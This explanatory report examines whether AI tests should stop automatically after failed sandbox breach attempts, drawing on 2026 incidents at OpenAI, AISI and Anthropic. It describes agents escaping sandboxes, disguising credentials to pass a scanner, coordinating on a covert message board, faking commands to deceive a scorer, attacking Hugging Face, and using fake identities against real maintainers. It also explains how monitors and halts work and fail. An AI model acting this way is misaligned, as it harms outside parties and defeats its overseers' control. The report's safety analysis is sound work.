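# Should an AI evaluation stop automatically when a model tries and fails to break out of its test environment?

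## What is a failed breach attempt, and what exactly would be halted?

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give to an AI model to measure what it can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations now test agents, which are models that work through many steps on their own, using tools such as a command line or web browser. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. An evaluation may consist of thousands of runs, since an agent that fails a task once may solve it on the next try.

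Cyber evaluations measure skill at hacking. In a common design, testers build a cyber range, a simulated computer network, and tell the agent to find a piece of data hidden in it. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes one such exercise with seven models, two ranges and 122 runs. ExploitGym, an evaluation that OpenAI uses, has 898 tasks, each requiring a working attack on a software flaw.

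Publicly sold models have filters that block dangerous requests, such as a request to write malware. A hacking test with the filters on would mostly measure the filters, so testers switch them off, a setting called reduced safeguards. OpenAI explained in its August 2026 technical report that it has to know a model's full ability before it can design safeguards to match. The agent being tested is therefore less restrained than any that customers use, and it has been told to attack something. OpenAI later found that restoring ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce its models' tendency to attack the infrastructure around an ExploitGym test more than a hundredfold. The subject matter also plays a part, because cyber evaluations favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) by Anthropic, which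 develops the Claude models. Testers also run these evaluations many thousands of times, so even rare behaviour has many chances to appear.

### What a sandbox keeps in

A run should stay inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a typical design in which the model runs outside the sandbox and, when it issues a command to run code, the testing software passes that command in. Three kinds of limits restrict which tools the model may use, keep it from taking over the host machine, and restrict its network connections. Engineers at METR, a non-profit evaluator, treat everything inside the sandbox as untrusted. They keep the key used to access the model out of it and block outgoing network traffic unless someone has expressly allowed it.

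Few sandboxes are completely sealed. An agent may need to install software or look something up, so testers leave openings, and what counts as a breach depends on which openings they meant to leave. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so the agents that targeted real people online in July 2026 had not broken out of their sandbox. Anthropic makes a similar distinction between an escape, in which a model exploits a flaw in the sandbox to reach systems it should be isolated from, and a misconfiguration, in which testers leave access open by mistake.

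A failed breach attempt is an action aimed at crossing a boundary of the test environment but stopped by a barrier. Much of what an agent does near a boundary is ambiguous, so it can be hard to tell whether an action was aimed at crossing it.

### From looking around to doing harm

Suppose testers tell an agent to find a password hidden on a practice server, and the agent's sandbox has no internet access. The agent's behaviour could reach any of six levels.

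| Rung | Invented example | State of the barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Looking around | The agent lists the files and settings of its own machine. | Untouched |
| Probing a boundary | It checks which neighbouring machines answer when it calls them. | Tested lightly, all intact |
| Blocked attempt | It tries to log in to the machine that hosts the sandbox, and the login fails. | One tested in earnest, and it held |
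| Partial breach | It gets into the host machine, but a firewall keeps it off the internet. | At least one defeated, at least one left |
| Contact with outside systems | It gets past the firewall and searches a public website for the password. | All the testers' own barriers defeated |
| Outside harm | It logs in to a stranger's account and copies private files. | The outsider's defences defeated as well |

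AISI notes that agents often explore a test environment to learn what they can use. A rule that stopped them for exploring would stop nearly every evaluation. Exploring can still reveal a lot, however. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers told an agent to find out all it could from inside a sandbox. It identified the institute by name, worked out an employee's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research. An agent that knows such things is more likely to find a weak spot, and may also behave differently because it can tell it is in a test.

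The boundary between probing and attempting a breach is blurred. A single request to a website that the sandbox cannot reach may be just habit, but it is hard to explain twenty reworded versions of an already refused request that way. Anthropic has built a classifier, an automated detector that watches runs live and reacts to "aggressive" probing as well as to attempted escapes and unexpected internet access. This sets the threshold slightly below a blocked attempt, but someone still has to decide which probing counts as aggressive.

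Judging one action at a time may also put an agent on the wrong rung of the ladder. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work for very long periods. Earlier models gave up when they met a barrier and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying. In one case it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could post its results on a public site. In another, a scanner stopped it from using a credential, so it disguised the credential to get it past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own. A blocked attempt by such a model may be an early move in a series, so evaluators need to place the whole series on the ladder.

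### Precursor or near miss

Older industries have two terms for events that stop short of an accident. *A Note on Definitions* (US National Academy of Engineering, 2004) defines a precursor as an event in the chain that leads to an accident, and a near miss as a chain of these events that needed only one more to cause the accident. It suggests treating a near miss as a particularly severe precursor.

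A blocked attempt can be either. Imagine two sandboxes with the same lock on the inside. Behind the lock in the well-kept sandbox stand a virtual machine, a firewall and a live monitor. In the neglected one somebody has misconfigured all three, and nothing stands behind the lock at all. An agent tries the same command on both locks and fails both times. The two transcripts are identical, word for word. Yet if each working barrier would give way to such an agent one time in ten, independently of the others, then an attempt of this kind gets all the way out of the well-kept sandbox one time in 10,000 and out of the neglected one time in ten. (The numbers are invented, and independence is a generous assumption, since one flaw can open several barriers at once.)

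Some engineers would not call the attempt on the well-kept sandbox a precursor. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and some other organisations reserve the term for events above a set severity, such as the complete failure of one safety system or the partial failure of two. A cleanly blocked attempt would not meet that definition, because nothing failed, but a partial breach would. The Academy's committee warned that if the threshold is too high, people miss significant events that nobody had foreseen, and if it is too low, false alarms overwhelm the system. It added that a precise definition may be impossible for new technologies or for systems that have had no quantitative risk analysis, and AI agents fit both descriptions.

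The international scale for nuclear events partly avoids this problem by grading incidents according to the defences that remain. In a 2001 edition of the manual, since replaced, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used level 2 for significant failures in safety provisions and level 3 for a "near accident" with no defence in depth remaining, meaning there were no further layers of protection behind those that had failed. Accidents begin at level 4, according to the NRC. The oil industry similarly ranks challenges to safety systems below actual leaks, in a four-tier set of indicators that Keim described in testimony for the American Petroleum Institute.

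Testers can only grade a blocked attempt this way if they know how many barriers were left, and they may be wrong. After its models reached real systems during tests in an outside company's environment, Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. When there is only one layer, every blocked attempt is a near miss or close to it, even if it looks routine in the log.

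### Five things that "halt" can mean

People who agree that a test should "stop" may have quite different things in mind. Roughly from the narrowest to the widest, they are:

1. Blocking the action. The agent's command does not go through, and the agent carries on with its task.
2. Ending the run. This agent's attempt at this task is over, while every other run continues. OpenAI has a milder version for its long-running model, in which a monitor pauses the session and the user decides whether the work should go on.
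3. Suspending the evaluation. All runs of the test stop. AISI did this in July 2026 and had ended every run within an hour of its first alert. OpenAI is developing tools to halt work by type of workload, agent or evaluation.
4. Withdrawing the model from use, for testing and for everything else. AISI cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company reports that it quarantined the weights, the numbers that make up a model, of the system mainly responsible for its own incident.
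5. Pausing training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on tasks, for the latest models it meant to release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

Real decisions do not always match a single item on the list. Immediately after its incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters on any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. That restriction was broader than suspending an evaluation but narrower than withdrawing a model.

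In a failed breach attempt, a barrier has already blocked the model's action, and the dispute is about whether anything more should follow. Ending the run stops the agent that made the attempt, but other runs may share its model, kind of task and sandbox, so they could also find any weak spot. Suspending the evaluation stops those runs too, including many in which nothing has gone wrong. People who ask whether a failed attempt should stop the evaluation mean this broader halt, although several of the measures that laboratories have announced only end the run.

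### Who or what decides

An automatic stop is a halt that a machine carries out without a human decision. For example, when Anthropic's classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person.

Under a default pause, people still decide whether to stop, but they must justify continuing. OpenAI's monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes to issue the alert, so an agent working at machine speed could continue for an hour between detection and the pause.

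Traditionally, a person looks at the alert and decides whether to stop the run. In late June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff decided that an ExploitGym run could continue. Two weeks later, agents in ExploitGym runs broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

In principle, any of these can govern any of the five halts. In practice, the automatic stops now in place act on single actions and single runs, and people decide on the wider halts. OpenAI, however, is working on a mechanism that would automate the default pause by terminating evaluations if paged staff do not answer within a short time. Its stated goal for severe cases is "fully autonomous shutdown".

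### Where the definitions strain

Some evaluations ask the model to escape. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* presents a benchmark of 18 scenarios in which the agent tries to get out of an inner sandbox surrounded by a hardened virtual machine. An automatic stop tied to the inner sandbox would end the test whenever a model did well, so it has to be tied to the outer virtual machine instead. Testers have to specify beforehand which boundaries the model may cross, and they may misjudge this, as when one model found a way out that AISI's designers had not intended. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports a more serious case, in which Claude Mythos Preview was told to attempt an escape and reached outside systems that its testers had not meant to be accessible. Anthropic now asks outside testers to have a model try to break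 out before an evaluation begins, under close supervision and without internet access, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

Other attempts come from broken tasks. On May 8, 2026, an OpenAI agent was mistakenly given an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet when it had no internet access. After reasoning at length, the agent tried to get online by breaking through an internal software service, and failed. Unsolved tasks can also cause trouble when they contain no outright mistake. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in July on the improvised message board they used to coordinate.

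A broken task can partly explain such an attempt, and an easy fix is to check beforehand that each task has a solution, as Anthropic now asks its partners to do. But a broken task is a weak reason to let the run continue, because the agent's reason for testing a barrier doesn't affect whether the barrier holds, and agents will meet impossible tasks outside the laboratory too. A broken task is also not always the whole explanation. AISI found that a faulty prompt had led some of its agents to believe there was no legitimate solution, but also that agents overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

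The spreadsheet attempt is also awkward because it took place in training. A failed attempt during an evaluation doesn't change the model, but reinforcement learning makes whatever earns a high score more likely. OpenAI found that probing of off-limits infrastructure increased over one of the training runs behind the model responsible for most of the July intrusion. If the model loses its score when a run is stopped, training may favour attempts that the detector misses, and the model may learn to evade the detector instead of respecting the boundary. Anthropic modified its classifier for training environments to avoid creating that incentive. A rule written only for evaluations would not have applied to the attempt of May 8, but OpenAI's new monitoring requirement covers both evaluations and training runs with tools.

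## What happened when OpenAI saw attempts and let its evaluations continue?

OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face on July 11, 2026, 64 days after one agent had tried and failed to reach the internet from its sandbox. OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble at least three times in between. The company continued its work after the first two, in late May and late June. After the third, on July 5, it paused its cyber evaluations, made repairs and resumed testing two days later.

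Most of the details come from two accounts published on August 26. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a review by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Much of what happened involved Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. OpenAI ran it internally so that agents without internet access could still install software. Artifactory itself could go online to fetch packages, which made it an opening in an otherwise closed wall, and many runs shared a single login for it. The main decision points, as OpenAI later reconstructed them, were these:

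| Date | What happened | OpenAI's response at the time | Days to July 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent in training tried to get online through Artifactory and failed | None reported | 64 |
| May 26 | Agents got online through Artifactory | An internal team noticed around this time, and the activity went on | 46 |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop | 14 |
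| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken over Artifactory, which had crashed the night before | Repairs, and a pause in cyber evaluations until July 7 | 6 |
| July 6 | Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory failed | None reported | 5 |
| July 8 | Agents got online again | None, because nobody noticed | 3 |

### The attempt that failed

The May 8 agent, which had the impossible spreadsheet task, failed in its attack on Artifactory but happened to write a file there during the attempt. Four days later, in a different training run, an agent that lacked a protein database file reasoned that some other agent might have it and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. By May 13, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. The shared login already allowed them to write files, so they didn't have to break anything to do this. The notes grew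 into the message board that agents used to coordinate.

Ending the spreadsheet run would have achieved very little, because the attempt had already failed and the message board began with another agent in another run. A wider pause could have helped if it had led an engineer to examine Artifactory. On May 26, 18 days after the failure, agents got online through Artifactory using the same general type of attack. An engineer who had checked in early May whether that attack could ever work might have found the weakness first.

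That argument relies heavily on hindsight. OpenAI mentions various other unsuccessful attacks but doesn't say how many, so outsiders can't tell how many its staff would have had to investigate before reaching the one that mattered. Broken tasks were also a routine problem. OpenAI says the scale of its training runs makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. If training had halted whenever an agent stuck on a task tried to get past a barrier, the halts might have been frequent, and engineers might have investigated the later ones less carefully.

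### What an internal team saw in late May

Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, along with instances of forbidden internet access. By then, agents had succeeded in crossing a boundary. OpenAI's technical report does not identify the team or explain what it did with the information.

On the same day, other agents, doing unrelated work with limited internet access, acted on outside systems. They found six Hugging Face access tokens that their owners had accidentally exposed, and used them to create a repository on the site and set up a relay for further web requests. This happened more than six weeks before the July intrusion, and OpenAI found no evidence connecting the two. The episode still belongs near the top of the ladder of severity.

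A halt in late May, unlike any later halt, could have kept the model that went on to drive the intrusion from learning some of its habits, which it picked up in training runs that began in May and June. OpenAI's review found training tasks in which agents were rewarded for going out of bounds. In one, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular "updated" time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent explored its surroundings, found that its browser had far more power over the machine than anyone had intended, used that power to change the time, and received a positive reward. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, also rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the model.

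Pausing training at that point might have produced a different model, though it is unclear how different. OpenAI traces the improvised communication partly to legitimate training in which agents learn to work together, and that training would presumably have resumed after any pause. By July, stopping a test could only keep the existing model away from things it could attack.

### The decision of June 27

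Agents gained wider access during June. On the evening of June 26, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator rights over Artifactory and created their own accounts there. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a systematic search for open connections on a network. Responders traced it to the evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

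OpenAI has published no reasons for this advice. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning by any employee. The explanation may be innocent, because a port sweep is ordinary behaviour for an agent told to hack something, and the responders may not have known about the administrator rights, which OpenAI mentions only as a finding of the July 5 investigation. A less innocent possibility is commercial pressure. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Straits Times, reports that two employees had warned top executives about security months earlier, and that executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. That exchange does not show what the on-call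 staff were thinking on June 27.

Even without knowing about the administrator rights, the responders knew enough to recognize that the activity was much more serious than a failed attempt. Agents that were supposed to be isolated were communicating and using a shared service to move through the network. A rule that covered only blocked attempts would not have settled this case, which needed a rule about partial breaches.

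A halt on June 27 would have interrupted the agents inside Artifactory, where they began running their own code on June 29, but it would not by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to new runs launched from July 7 onwards, and they got out through a different flaw. To prevent that attack, OpenAI would have had to follow the halt with a thorough investigation and then change how it ran its tests. It would have had 14 days to do this before the attack, and its next halt showed that such work could go wrong.

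### A halt, a repair and a restart

Late on July 4, the agents' constant activity overloaded Artifactory and took it down. Responders investigating the outage on July 5 found unauthorised accounts, storage areas and add-on programs, and realised that somebody or something had gained administrator control. They took the system offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They brought a rebuilt version online at 01:16 UTC on July 6, less than six hours after opening a security incident. OpenAI removed the shared login from new work, closed the route to administrator rights and restricted the requests that agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops Artifactory.

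Meanwhile, several evaluations stood idle. On July 7 OpenAI gave approval to restart experiments, as Wijk and colleagues learned from the company.

OpenAI halted its cyber evaluations before the attack on Hugging Face, and for a good reason. The halt failed because OpenAI repaired a software flaw but left the agents' behaviour largely unexamined. By OpenAI's account, the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand the significance of agents communicating with one another. Yet one team had seen message board activity in late May, and the June 27 responders had identified the board. Rebuilding Artifactory erased the board as a side effect, but the model had been trained while the earlier board was available, and its agents built another within two days of the restart.

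At 12:56 UTC on July 6, less than 12 hours after the rebuild, three attempts to reach outside addresses through Artifactory failed with errors. OpenAI's timeline does not identify what made them, and the cyber evaluations were still paused. This event comes closest in the case to the question of whether a failed attempt should trigger a halt, because something tried and failed to cross a boundary that OpenAI had just repaired.

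An engineer could reasonably have taken the errors as good news, because the new restrictions seemed to be working. But the errors were also a sign that something was still trying to get out the same way, and 35 hours later agents got out. If a rule had kept the evaluations paused until someone traced and explained the three attempts, the runs that attacked Hugging Face would not have started on July 7. They might well have started on July 8 or 9, though, since investigating three error messages would not necessarily have exposed the previously unknown flaw that agents used next. To prevent the attack instead of just delaying it, the investigator would have had to ask why agents kept looking for a way out, as well as whether this one was blocked.

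### From the open internet to Hugging Face

The first runs that Wijk and colleagues examined started at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. About three hours later, agents in OpenAI's environment reached a public bug-tracking website. This set off no alarm, so a rule for halting the test would not have been triggered. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but had not applied them to these evaluations.

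Over the next two days, more attempts failed and some succeeded. On July 9 an agent took control of the virtual machine surrounding its sandbox and tried to go online from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then found a way around them through Artifactory. An automatic stop triggered by the blocked connection would have ended that run before the agent found a way around the controls, but other agents had already been online for a day and could share what they learned on a message board.

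Harm to outside parties also began on July 9, two days before the date usually given for the start of the Hugging Face compromise. Agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and later used it as a base. On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. Early on July 11 agents extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. In less than 13 hours they went from running code in one part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. By the time Hugging Face shut them out on July 13, they had run code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

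Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know its own agents were behind the breach when it contacted Hugging Face on July 17. It got in touch as a customer worried that the breach had affected its data. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs on July 19, after an alert about a separate intrusion into its own systems, and linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach the next day.

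### Why stopping one agent would not have been enough

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent joined in.

The agents wanted to pass a test, and nearly all the tasks they discussed on the board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those tasks make up 22 percent of ExploitGym. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks may be impossible. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer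 would check how they had obtained their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first day.

Removing the unsolvable tasks would have taken away much of the motive. Smaller budgets might have done the same, since OpenAI found that agents became more likely to probe their sandbox and join the board the longer they worked. OpenAI could have taken either measure before the first run, without halting anything.

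The board also made ending a single run, one of the narrower kinds of halt, less effective. The agent that founded the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and the newcomer went on to direct work by hundreds of others. Agents with little budget left sometimes volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would teach the group something. If OpenAI had ended a run after a failed attempt, the other agents would have lost one participant but kept everything that agent had posted. Material could also outlast a whole group of runs. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) describes how agents powered by a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it on July 19 to create a new administrator credential.

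An unexplained mass stop during the attack offers some evidence about what a broader halt might have done. At around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running at once. All 11 agents that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators were gone by early that day. Wijk and colleagues do not know why the agents stopped, but suspect that some external process killed the runs. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped considerably, although the surviving agents were still copying its source code on July 13. The investigators also attribute part of the decline to the attack's disappointing results, since it had turned up little about the scorer. The mass stop probably helped, but it came too late to prevent the breach and left enough agents running to make it worse.

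### What the outside review could check

Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, including the agents' chains of thought. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), far too much for three people to read, so the three had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

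The investigators reported that their AI assistants once overlooked a large amount of data and once invented differences between two datasets. The assistants also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that the assistants had lied. These problems matter more for the account of the agents' motives than for the size of the message board, which could be checked against a copy of the board. The investigators also traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and concluded that their records covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

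One of their findings seems to conflict with OpenAI's. At least 96 transcripts contained faked commands, where an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes were small tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to deceive the scorer. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two statements may refer to different logs. If they refer to the same logs, a monitor that relies on recorded commands could miss the action that was supposed to stop a test.

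The review contains little about OpenAI's earlier decisions. It formally covered June 26 to July 13, but almost all its material dates from July 7 or later, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before Artifactory was rebuilt. The agreement with OpenAI excluded the incidents in training, the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, and the quality of its investigation and repair plans. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, considered these limits even more frightening than the findings. Outsiders depend on what OpenAI has chosen to publish about the failed attempt of May 8, the team that noticed in late May, the advice of June 27, and the repair of July 5.

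### How much to allow for hindsight

OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying summary, published the same day, says they "should have". Neither document specifies which signals.

The warning signs were not equally clear at the time. On May 8, one agent among a great many failed at something, and it would be harsh to blame anyone for not stopping work over it. The three errors of July 6 deserved more attention because they came right after a break-in, although each could have looked like proof that the repair had worked. Continuing after the late May sighting and the June 27 alert is much harder to excuse. People had seen agents doing what the environment was supposed to prevent, so they could tell something was wrong without knowing about Hugging Face. The case therefore supports stopping after a partial breach more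 strongly than stopping after every blocked attempt. For blocked attempts, it supports the more modest step of finding out what the agent was trying to do and whether another agent could succeed.

OpenAI estimates that the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But the company had studied this same incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, and a monitor tuned on one attack will naturally do well when tested on it. A warning one day ahead could also have come after the agents took over the application on Modal.

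People disagree about how unusual the incident was. OpenAI called it a warning shot, but also an "outlier scenario" caused by a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, personally considers it far more severe than any previously public misbehaviour by AI agents, and thinks later groups of agents may be much better at covering their tracks. The final chapter of Cotra's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is titled "The clearest warning shot we might ever get". The July agents focused on fooling an automated scorer and wrote openly about it in their chains of thought. Cotra thinks they could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool people.

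Better tasks and stronger sandboxes should make a repeat unlikely if OpenAI is right that the combination was rare. But if Cotra is right, clumsy, visible failures like that of May 8 may become rarer as agents improve, even if the agents are no less inclined to break out. A laboratory that waited for clearer evidence before investigating such failures might then miss it because its agents had learned to hide it.

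## Would a rule about breach attempts have caught the other incidents of 2026?

A rule about breach attempts would have missed most of the other incidents. OpenAI's agents had to break through something to reach Hugging Face. In the incidents that AISI and Anthropic disclosed, agents reached real people and companies through connections that were already open, so there were no failed breach attempts to trigger the rule.

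### AISI's agents had permission to be online

The agents in AISI's July exercise had internet access so that they could download tools. Between July 25 and 28, in 10 of the 122 runs, they used that access against people and organisations unrelated to the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running list of such incidents, reproduces AISI's outline of the run, which covers 34.5 hours. The agent searched the code-sharing site GitHub for words related to its task and apparently mistook an unrelated project for part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project and emailed the maintainers under false names. When somebody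 warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it, then used a second account to post a supposedly independent review.

The agent did get around one barrier, switching to Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, after GitHub restricted some of its traffic. A rule about breaching the testers' own barriers would not have covered this, because the restriction was GitHub's. AISI's security team spotted the Tor traffic through general network monitoring on the morning of July 28, and the halt followed within the hour.

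The halt was fast, but the agents had been acting against outsiders since July 25, and the alert depended on one agent choosing an unusual network. Until then, the main protection had been outsiders' own caution. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases. It later searched about 40,000 old transcripts for behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

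### Anthropic's testers thought there was no connection

Anthropic's four incidents all took place in hacking exercises built by one outside company, Irregular. Each agent was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but Irregular's environment was connected because of a configuration mistake.

| Claude model | What went wrong first | What it did to outsiders | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
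| Mythos 5 | Credentials inside the exercise opened a route to the internet | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, then used a leaked credential to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | Downloaded the company's user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
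| Internal research model | The target machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system and planted a remote-control script | The model recognised a real company's name and stopped |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The agent accidentally knocked its own target offline, and the command for giving up did not work | Gained administrator access to a stranger's machine and read one person's details | The run used up its budget |

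No tester stopped any of these runs, which lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic found the first three incidents in July by searching roughly 141,000 old transcripts. That search missed a batch of transcripts, and staff found the fourth incident, from January, in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

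Models from other companies had similar accidents in Irregular's tests. Willison's list includes an OpenAI model, a Meta model and Google's Gemini, which got into three companies' systems in May. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it normally checks that a fictional name doesn't belong to a real business, but that it overlooked a little-known web domain in one evaluation.

A rule based on failed attempts can miss cases like these, because an attempt fails only if something blocks it. Testers will see more blocked attempts when containment is better, and may see none when it has failed completely. A much simpler alarm, triggered by any connection to the internet, would have worked in all four of Anthropic's incidents, since the testers believed that their agents were offline. Anthropic's live classifier now includes this alarm, and the company reports that it reliably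 catches these incidents, though engineers built it after the first of them had come to light.

### Telling the agent that its target was real

In July, Anthropic leaned towards the view that the agents would have stopped by themselves if they had understood that they were on the real internet. It described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures because the agents kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It changed its mind in September, after researchers replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence.

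The researchers restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to publishing the malicious package, and added signs that the internet was real. The model then noted that its target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but the share in which it carried on acting outside the sandbox stayed at about 45 percent. It refrained from uploading the package by that route only when told outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, and in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

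Reminders about the limits of the task quickly lost their effect. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when a reminder was the last thing it read, but 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. Evidence that the business had existed for years made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model accessed the company's system from about 69 percent to 23 percent, and nearly all of the remaining access was reading.

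AISI replayed its own incident in October (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). It edited the summary that an agent receives when a run has grown too long for its memory, and added up to 16 clarifications, each indicating either that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise or that the agent was on the real internet. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 replays. When AISI also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model did so in 3 of 25.

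AISI's result looks worse than Anthropic's, where one flat statement was enough to stop the model from using its original route. Placement may explain some of the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the output the model had just received, while AISI's clarifications sat in a long summary of earlier work, and the model in AISI's replay was already about to submit its malicious code. Either way, warning the agent is a poor substitute for ending the run.

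Questioning the agent would not have helped much either. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 directly, after it had seen enough of the clarifications, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked when they let it resume the task. Five of the six other models in the comparison also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that a real person would be harmed.

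Anthropic published its own study of the AISI incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day in October that AISI announced the replay. The study reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, although AISI has found no resulting harm. The model also invented people to pressure the maintainer, which Anthropic called "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

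### Do agents that test walls also attack strangers?

A rule about breach attempts could still help with the other incidents if the models that try to break out are also the ones that misbehave in other ways. A laboratory could then treat a breach attempt as a warning about a model's conduct in general. Anthropic's simulations give some reason to doubt that the same models do both.

In one set of tests, the company recreated the conditions of the incidents by giving models a hacking exercise that they could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. It counted severely harmful acts, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 committed at least one in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. In another set, the company gave the models ordinary programming jobs they could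 not finish without probing or crossing a sandbox boundary.

| Claude model | Tried to leave the sandbox | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 27% |
| Mythos 5 | 59% | 82% |
| Opus 4.6 | 56% | 21% |
| Opus 4.7 | 48% | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | 35% | 39% |
| Sonnet 5 | 26% | 12% |
| Opus 5 | 15% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0% | 33% |

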